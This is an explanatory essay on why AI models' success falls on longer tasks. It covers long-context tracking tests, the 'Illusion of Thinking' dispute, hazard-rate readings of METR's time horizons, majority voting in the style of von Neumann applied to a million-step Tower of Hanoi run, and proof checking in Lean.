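Researchers can separate the effect of more text from the effect of more steps by holding one constant and varying the other. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on following a variable's value through six steps within increasingly long texts. Accuracy fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens, though the number of steps stayed the same. The same model could still find a single fact perfectly in a text of 28,000 tokens, so text length harmed its ability to combine several pieces of information much more than its ability to look one up.

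*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports a test of Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options in a single pass. Jev found every record correctly in logs of up to 20,000 tokens. But when researchers asked for a user's current list of projects, which depended on all the updates in the log, accuracy dropped with as few as two updates. With 16 updates, it was between 53% and 80%. Of the 145 wrong answers, 134 gave a list that had been correct earlier, so Jev was failing to apply all the updates even though it could find each one when asked.

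*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several abilities separately within the same run. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed 400 records one at a time. Each record had a short code, two numbers to add and a random word to copy. The model also had to number its answers consecutively and report a duplicate whenever a code had appeared before. Serval ran the test 20 times on each of two computers.

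The three abilities behaved very differently:

- The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either computer.
- Errors in handling the current record stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step, although the data don't rule out a modest rise.
- The chance of a first duplicate error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

Length alone may not explain the last figure, because the later steps were also harder. Duplicates of codes from 150 or 300 steps back could occur only late in the run, and the model missed 20 of 80 at 150 steps and 8 of 80 at 300. It missed no more duplicates from 5 or 40 steps back in the second half than in the first. But it wrongly reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half and once in the first, perhaps because it had far more old codes to confuse them with.

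When Serval then added a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, while errors on the current record hardly changed. In another experiment, he altered one of the model's past answers so that its counter was 10 too high. In every run, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. This behavior fits the two-state model with a correction rate of zero. When Serval stated the true count before every message, the language model returned to it within two steps. A single reminder after the first error gave mixed results.

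The counter lasted 400 steps, while Qwen3-32B's running total failed within 15, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to when a model will fail. Adding 1 to the last number is much easier than looking up a value and adding it to a total. Serval used only one simple task and one family of models, without thinking, and models may behave differently when they think.

Malek and colleagues tested thinking models on tasks that people would find tedious but not hard. In one, the model counts how often each word on a list occurs in a paragraph. Each figure comes from 20 problems, and a model passed a problem if at least one of its five attempts was right.

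| Model | 1 word, short paragraph | 1 word, longer paragraph | 6 words, short paragraph | 6 words, longer paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 90% | 95% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 75% | 30% |

DeepSeek-R1 could handle more words to count or a longer paragraph, but not both. OpenAI's o1 seems reliable on this task, but it scored below 40% when paragraphs were much longer and it had to count at least three words. These models are all out of date, and such results often change with the next release. The experiment also increases the amount of text and the number of steps together, so it can't separate their effects.

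Malek and colleagues found another cause by reading the models' answers. On logic problems with four options, models sometimes looked for a quick way to rule options out instead of working through the formula. This works on small formulas but fails on large ones. The accuracy of a model that guesses this way falls with length even though it never writes out the derivation, and from the final scores alone we could easily mistake this for errors building up over many steps.

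### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

All of these causes came up in an argument that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of thinking models. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could make larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They analysed 25 attempts at each size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

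Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy on every puzzle fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Thinking models could solve larger puzzles than ordinary models, but their accuracy eventually collapsed too. Near that point, they also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that thinking models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

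Part of the collapse may come from measuring the puzzle's size by the number of disks. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. If a model made a fatal mistake on 0.2% of moves, however many disks there were, its chance of solving the puzzle would still fall quickly as disks were added.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
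| 6 | 63 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.03% |

This would look like a sudden loss of ability on a graph with the number of disks on the horizontal axis, although the model itself doesn't change. Sinha and colleagues interpret the result similarly. The models followed the right procedure for many moves before failing, so they evidently knew it and made mistakes in carrying it out. This would also explain why giving them the algorithm made no difference, but not why they wrote less reasoning on the larger puzzles.

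The best-known reply was the *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to Malek and colleagues, it began as a joke, but they considered some of its criticisms legitimate. Lawsen argued that the Apple researchers had mistaken a limit on output for a limit on reasoning, because a model can't list more moves than fit in its answer. If each move takes ten tokens, this objection applies at 13 disks, where the list would need about 82,000 tokens. At ten disks the list needs about 10,000, so the output limit is a weaker explanation for failure.

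The Apple researchers also counted models as failing when they didn't solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, which is a decisive objection to those results. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and the rules restrict who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. This removed the limit on output, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth.

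All the River Crossing puzzles tested had a solution. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although those solutions are far shorter. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair return, and the player repeats this until everyone is across. With a boat for three, few legal moves lead toward a solution, so the player has to search. In this puzzle, the difficulty of finding the next step mattered much more than the number of steps.

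The critics were therefore right about River Crossing and partly right about output limits. The 2025 models did fail on the Tower of Hanoi. But we would expect such failures from models that can follow the procedure and occasionally make a mistake, so they are weak evidence that the models can't reason.

### Longer tasks on models of 2026

*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine newer models on more realistic tasks, where researchers can't keep every step equally easy. The software tasks were based on interactive web apps and ranked by depth from 1 to 8. The average success rate fell from 83.4% at depth 1 to 23.1% at depth 8. The typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens, but most of this growth occurred by depth 4, and success kept falling after that. At the same depth, tasks with longer prompts had only slightly lower scores. Prompt length therefore doesn't explain most of the decline,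 but the deeper tasks may contain harder steps as well as more of them.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on writing programs that simulate events in a 3D world, where each stage has to cause the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and Fable 5.1's score fell by a similar amount when it ran inside the coding tool Claude Code. Over the same number of stages, GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex tool, so the effect of length also depends on the software around the model.

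## Does AI agents' success on longer tasks fall at a fixed rate?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI agents do on long tasks. METR collects tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning that a computer can mark, and times skilled people doing them. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a program for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips. It takes a human programmer about eight hours. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, when several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person took two hours and another took eight, the task would count as four hours long.

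### The time horizon

METR then has an AI agent (a language model with software that lets it run commands and use tools) attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. Written out, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β controls how steeply success falls. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The agent may need far less time than a person, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can keep working.

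Horizons have grown from minutes to hours since 2023, when GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. GPT-5's was about 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

The warning reflects a shortage of long tasks. In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its suite,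 its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

METR's next update added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Megan Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

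### Ord's half-life hypothesis

The logistic curve describes how success falls but doesn't explain it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. He suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Success then falls in the same way as the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

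P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the exponential step model with minutes of human time in place of steps, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

Horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Ord calculated that if the hazard rate kept halving at that pace, the 90% horizon would reach any given length about two years later than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years later.

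The data fitted a constant hazard reasonably well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Under a constant hazard the ratio would be 0.32, and the difference was within the margin of error. Ord thought his curve fitted about as well as METR's overall, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes. He called the results suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

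People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the human data combine people of different abilities, which would make success fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard.

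### Hamilton's Weibull curves

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull distribution is a standard tool for studying how machines wear out and how long patients survive. Its formula is

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes during the task. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. If κ is above 1, the risk rises, as it does for an ageing car. The following table compares curves with the same 50% horizon.

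| Shape κ | Hazard ten times further into the task | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at twice the horizon | Success at ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.23 times as high | 74% | 41% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 times as high | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.79 times as high | 92% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 1 | the same | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times as high | 98% | 14% | practically 0 |

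Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value. He concluded that models do not accumulate errors and that their risk of failure falls during a task, though more slowly than a person's.

This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a half-life after all. His main reason was that the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. It had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which a lower, more human shape would produce, yet its estimated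 shape was much like that of other models.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence than it looks. The emptysqua.re review notes that people could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, whereas the models failed only by submitting wrong answers. Because of this difference and the mixture of abilities that Ord mentioned, the human figure of 0.37 may have little to do with how people correct their mistakes.

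### Why the curve cannot show a falling hazard

METR's curve uses different tasks at different lengths, not longer versions of the same tasks, so nobody has observed the same agent on the same task after one hour and after eight. A mix of easy and hard tasks can therefore make the hazard seem to fall, just as a mix of easy and hard problems can make a reasoner seem to improve with practice.

Suppose half the tasks of any length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The last column shows the success rates we would predict from the agent's results on 30-minute tasks if we assumed one constant hazard for all tasks.

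| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | One constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 6% |

The average falls much more slowly than the last column. A Weibull curve fitted only to the averages would have a shape parameter below 1, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

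OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures that may involve the same effect. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents had an estimated success rate of 46% on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If every task had the same constant hazard, doubling the length should have reduced 46% to about 21%. But success also differed greatly by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The two length groups contain different tasks, and OpenAI estimated the human times, so the figures can't show whether the agents became more reliable as they worked.

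Ord raised the problem of mixed tasks in a 2025 footnote. Ruiqi Zhao worked out how much it matters in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a November 2026 preprint. He assumed that the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve, that all tasks share the same shape *k*, and that some tasks are riskier than others. A fitted curve then sets only a lower limit on *k*. If METR's formula fits the averages with β = 0.8, the true shape within each task could be any value from 0.8 upwards, and each would give exactly the same curve. A Weibull fit with a shape of 0.6 likewise shows only that *k* is at least 0.6.

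Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty. The fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than any of Hamilton's estimates for the leading models. Hamilton's estimates may therefore describe the curve accurately without showing whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Collecting more tasks would not help, because even knowing the curve exactly would not settle the question.

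### What repeated runs can add

METR usually runs an agent several times on each task, and how often those runs agree gives information that the average success rate doesn't. In the two-group example, two separate runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 71% of the time if the task is easy (0.84 × 0.84) and 6% of the time if it is hard, or 38% on average. A single run has the same chance of succeeding on a two-hour task.

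A constant hazard implies this match, because two one-hour runs then carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. This holds for every task, so it holds for any mixture of tasks. If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour of a long run would be safer than the first. Two one-hour runs would then be riskier than one two-hour run, and the matching single-run success rate would occur on tasks longer than two hours. If the hazard rose, the match would occur at less than two hours. In Zhao's model, the matching length is 2^(1/k) times the original length, which is a factor of 2 when *k* is 1, 4 when *k* is 0.5 and about 1.4 when *k* is 2.

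Mixing easy and hard tasks always makes the average curve flatter than the curves for the individual tasks. When runs of the same task nearly always agree, the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty, so averaging flattens the curve a lot. The individual curves must then be steep to produce the average that METR observes.

METR's runs of the same task often have the same outcome. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Zhao cites their finding that an agent's runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. He also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's calculation that the 50% horizon for four successes out of four is on average about 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one success. With a constant hazard, it would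 be four times shorter.

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public data sets, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The sets share 155 tasks, so the newer one is not an independent check. He found no sign of a declining hazard. For every model in both sets and every task selection he counted as evidence, the 95% interval for *k* included 1 or lay above it. Zhao notes that failing to detect a decline does not show that there is none.

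The results for the five leading models in the older data suggest a rising hazard. The table gives the task length at which one run is as likely to succeed as two runs at the original length are to both succeed. It uses only pairs of runs that METR started at different times.

| Model | Estimated shape *k* | Matching length (constant hazard = 2) | 95% interval for matching length |
|---|---|---|---|
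| o4-mini | 2.7 | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 |
| o3 | 2.6 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 |

The newer data are less clear. With all the tasks and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten leading models seem to have a rising hazard. Only five have enough pairs from different times for the stricter comparison, and three of those still seem to have one. But the result was not significant for any of the ten when Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had timed people, or only those for which it had estimated the human time. Smaller samples give wider intervals, which may be part of the reason, but the typical estimate across all models also moved towards a constant hazard. Errors in the human times or differences between the two kinds of task could explain this, but Zhao could not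 identify the cause.

### Conditions on the result

The method needs several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that chance events affect each run of a task independently. If a server fault spoils five runs that METR launched together, the task looks impossible for the agent because all five failed, and the hazard seems to rise. Zhao therefore gives more weight to runs from different times, but those runs could still share some causes of failure. In the older data, a remaining correlation of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the model, would by itself be enough to remove the result. In the newer data, 0.26 would be enough for the most sensitive model.

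The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, as it was in the two-group example, where half were hard. If long tasks were more often hard, comparing one-hour and two-hour tasks would measure a change in the tasks as well as in the agent. The result could also be wrong if METR reran some tasks more often because of their difficulty. Zhao's estimates also assume that METR's formula describes the average curve correctly. Without this assumption, the intervals were too wide to be useful.

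Errors in the human times could have the opposite effect. If the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the estimated *k* tends to be too low, so the true hazard would rise even more steeply than Zhao estimated.

Even if all of this holds, the result describes a hazard "within" a task only if a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Without that assumption, a *k* above 1 means only that an agent's chance of failing a particular task grows more than proportionally with the time the task takes a person. This could happen because errors lead to further errors, as in the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, or because the difficulty of tasks for an AI grows faster than the time they take a person.

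Zhao's negative result is therefore much stronger than his positive one. Mathematically, the horizon curve can't establish a declining hazard, and readers can check the idea by hand with the two-group example. The claim that the hazard rises rests on one preprint, a few models and untested assumptions.

### Why 99% horizons are so uncertain

People who want to use an agent without checking its work often need it to be right far more than half the time. But curves with the same 50% horizon can have very different 99% horizons. The next table extrapolates from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, like the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, using three different curves.

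| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's formula, β = 1 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 hours | 48 hours | 49 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 43 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The last two columns are nearly the same at 20%, and distinguishing them at 80% would take a lot of data. They differ by a factor of about 12 at 99% and more than 50 at 99.9%. Ord reports that on the actual data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's formula does. Hamilton found that the gap grows to a factor of about 100 at even higher reliability.

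Hamilton's comparison favoured the Weibull for seven models and the logistic for seven others, so fit alone doesn't settle which curve is right. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Measuring them directly would require a huge number of easy tasks, because failures at that level are rare. Hamilton estimates that detecting a difference in failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Tasks that take a person a few seconds are also very different from tasks that take a day, so success on the short ones may be weak evidence of reliability on the long ones.

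A horizon at 80% or 99% can also mean two things. A 99% horizon may be the length at which an agent succeeds on 99% of all tasks, including unusually hard ones, or the length at which it succeeds 99% of the time on a typical task. The two may be close at 50%, but they differ more at higher levels because a few tasks that the agent always fails can keep its average below 99% at any length. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the choice between these definitions changes even the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

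Horizons on METR's tasks also may not apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculated that the 80% horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the 80% horizon OpenAI's agents achieve on the company's own research tasks. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them.

### Human time and steps in a derivation

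METR's scores record whether the finished work is correct, so the hazard in these studies is different from the error rate per step of a derivation. An agent might make twenty mistakes in a task, fix them all and pass, or make one mistake and fail. A low hazard can therefore come from accurate steps or from good recovery, and the scores do not show which.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. So going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks adds much less difficulty for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the length by ten. Under a constant hazard per minute, by contrast, an agent that succeeded on 90% of 3-minute tasks would succeed on only 35% of 30-minute ones.

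Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways as well, as Hamilton stressed. An agent could make no mistakes on anything it knows how to do but fail whenever a task requires an idea it can't find. Longer tasks are more likely to require such an idea, so its success would fall with length. Because it would get the same result on every run of a task, Zhao's method would produce a steeply rising hazard, even though no errors were building up. Real agents probably fail both from accumulated errors and from missing ideas, and the high agreement between runs suggests that success depends heavily on the choice of task.

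The data count against the simplest version of Ord's hypothesis, in which an agent has the same half-life on every task. They also show that the 50% horizon grew at least 240-fold in about three years, from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview. If every language model had GPT-4's half-life of 4 minutes, the chance of completing a 16-hour task would be 1 in 2^240.

To find out how the risk changes during a task, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points and run each shortened version many times. Zhao recommends this design and suggests inserting errors to see whether agents recover. The running-total and record-keeping tests by Sinha and colleagues and by Serval do something similar with artificial tasks, where every step has a known right answer. These tests are better evidence about long derivations than time horizons are, although their tasks are much less like the work people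 use agents for.

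## How far can repetition and checking remove errors?

Repeating a calculation and comparing the answers removes many errors. In his 1956 paper *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out when this can make a whole machine reliable even though all its parts sometimes fail. He considered both computers and nervous systems.

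### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Suppose three circuits compute the same yes-or-no answer, and each is independently wrong with probability η. The majority is wrong only if at least two circuits are, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. If η is 10%, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But the part that takes the vote can also fail. If it outputs the opposite of the majority with probability ε, the error rate after the vote is

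η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the voting parts fail 1% of the time (ε = 1%), one vote reduces an error rate of 10% to 3.7%. Voting again on three such outputs lowers it to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it to just over 1%. With ε at 20%, repeated voting pushes the error rate up towards 50%, where the output is no better than a coin toss. The threshold is ε = 1/6, below which the voting parts can keep errors in check through any number of rounds.

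This scheme needs three copies of everything before each vote, so the machine triples in size with every level of the computation. Von Neumann therefore designed another scheme, in which a bundle of many wires carries each signal. After each operation, a layer of parts takes votes among randomly chosen wires in the bundle, so the few errors don't accumulate. If the parts fail rarely enough, a thicker bundle can make the chance of a wrong signal as small as we like. But his examples needed thousands of wires per bundle.

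He also assumed that parts fail independently. If every copy of a circuit has the same design fault, they all fail on the same input, so adding copies doesn't help.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to correct a language model's errors on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had begun to fail at about eight disks.

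The software made a separate call to the model for every move. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the software put into the next prompt. The prompts left out the rest of the run, so the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed couldn't occur.

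For each move, the software collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, while shorter ones were wrong on the order of once in a thousand. In early tests the researchers repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, but they found that a formatting mistake was often a sign of confused reasoning.

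They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning, because trials on sample moves suggested it would finish the task more cheaply than the other proprietary models. In those trials, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most moves needed only the first three votes, though one took 18 rounds.

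### How large a lead the vote needs

Let *p* be the probability that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are identical. The vote ends when one answer leads by *k* votes.

Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now change every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). This is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the original probability, whatever *w* is. A wrong result is therefore ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as a right one. The two probabilities add up to 1, because the vote is certain to end eventually, so

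P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the steps are independent, the probability that all *s* steps are right is this number to the power *s*.

With *p* at 0.99 and *k* at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps. A 20-disk puzzle has slightly more steps than that, so the chance of a perfect solution is only about 34%. With *p* at 0.998, the vote goes wrong about once in 124 million steps, and the chance rises to about 99%.

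| Lead required, *k* | Perfect solution if p = 0.9 | if p = 0.99 | if p = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1.5% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 34% | 99.2% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 98.9% | 99.998% |
| 8 | 97.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Without voting, a model with *p* at 0.998 would have an even chance of getting through just 346 steps.

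The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. At *p* = 0.99, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so the task can be 99 times as long with the same overall reliability. If δ is the chance of failure we are willing to accept, the lead has to be at least about

k = ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

which grows only with the logarithm of *s*. For 95% reliability at *p* = 0.99, a lead of 4 is enough for a million steps and a lead of 7 for a trillion. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), so a lead of 3 takes only slightly more than three calls per step.

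Voting on each step also takes much less computation than voting on long stretches of work. Suppose every call produced 1,000 moves, each with a 1% chance of error. Only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so the software would have to collect an enormous number of replies before the correct sequence appeared several times. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

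### Which reasoning meets the conditions?

This arithmetic applies only if the task can be split into steps that the model can do separately. The Tower of Hanoi is unusually easy to split, because the next move depends only on the position of the disks. But a line in a proof may depend on any earlier line, and a decision in a large software project may depend on a remark someone made weeks before. In the experiment, the researchers had also worked out the strategy and the steps in advance. They have begun testing a version in which the model divides up the problem itself, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

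Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, because it makes the most likely answer win more often, whether or not it is right. Suppose that at one step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by 3 votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 reduces this to less than 2%. A single step like this would probably ruin a million-step task, however accurate the model was on all the others.

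Repetition also helps less if the answers go wrong on the same steps. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. But the trial was too small to detect a few especially difficult positions among a million. If errors had been independent, only one or two moves in the full task should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The researchers counted many more when they allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies eliminated some of the shared errors, but a few positions still had much higher error rates for no apparent reason. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt or using several models to make shared errors less common.

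Shared failures seem common in more realistic work. On METR's tasks, for example, an agent's repeated runs of the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. Voting helps little on a task that the agent fails every time.

Open-ended reasoning rarely meets all of these conditions. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they tested only execution. Applying a fixed rule to thousands of separate records is close to their experiment, but choosing a lemma for a difficult proof differs because most attempts will probably fail. If several plans would work, two good answers may not match, so someone has to judge whether they are equivalent, and that judgement can also be wrong.

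Voting can still help when a problem isn't split into steps, if different lines of reasoning lead to one short answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which voting on final answers raised a model's accuracy on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. They argue that voting works when a model makes different slips on each attempt, and fails when the model lacks a fact and so makes the same mistake every time. But they have no way to predict which kind of error a problem will produce.

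### Proof assistants

With a reliable checker, the right answer does not have to be the most likely one. If a model finds a valid step only once in a hundred attempts and produces the same invalid step every other time, a vote will almost certainly choose the invalid step. A program that can recognise valid steps will reject the invalid ones, and the model will succeed after a hundred attempts on average.

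Computers have produced formal proofs since 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theorist. According to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), it could prove 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Programs called proof assistants can check proofs written by a person or an AI. In Lean, for example, the writer states a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Large programs fill in routine details, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks that every step follows one of a fixed set of rules.

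Only the kernel needs to be right for the steps to be valid. If the AI makes a mistake or one of the large programs has a bug, the kernel rejects the proof. Such an error wastes time but does not produce a false theorem.

Suppose a derivation has 10,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step. Without a checker, the author would make about ten mistakes on average, with less than one chance in 20,000 of making none. With a checker, the author can find the invalid steps and redo them. If the new steps have the same error rate, there is about a 1% chance of needing another round of repairs, and the kernel won't accept the proof until every step is valid. A longer proof takes more work to write and check, but its length no longer adds a risk of invalid steps. The remaining doubt about the kernel does not accumulate with each step, because the same program checks them all.

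Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalises the twin prime conjecture as "for every N, there is a pair of primes that differ by 2", and forgets to say that the pair must be greater than N. They can prove this with 3 and 5, and Lean will accept the proof. Similarly, if the definition of a "safe" system has contradictory conditions, no system can satisfy it, and Lean will accept proofs both that every safe system is fast and that every safe system is slow.

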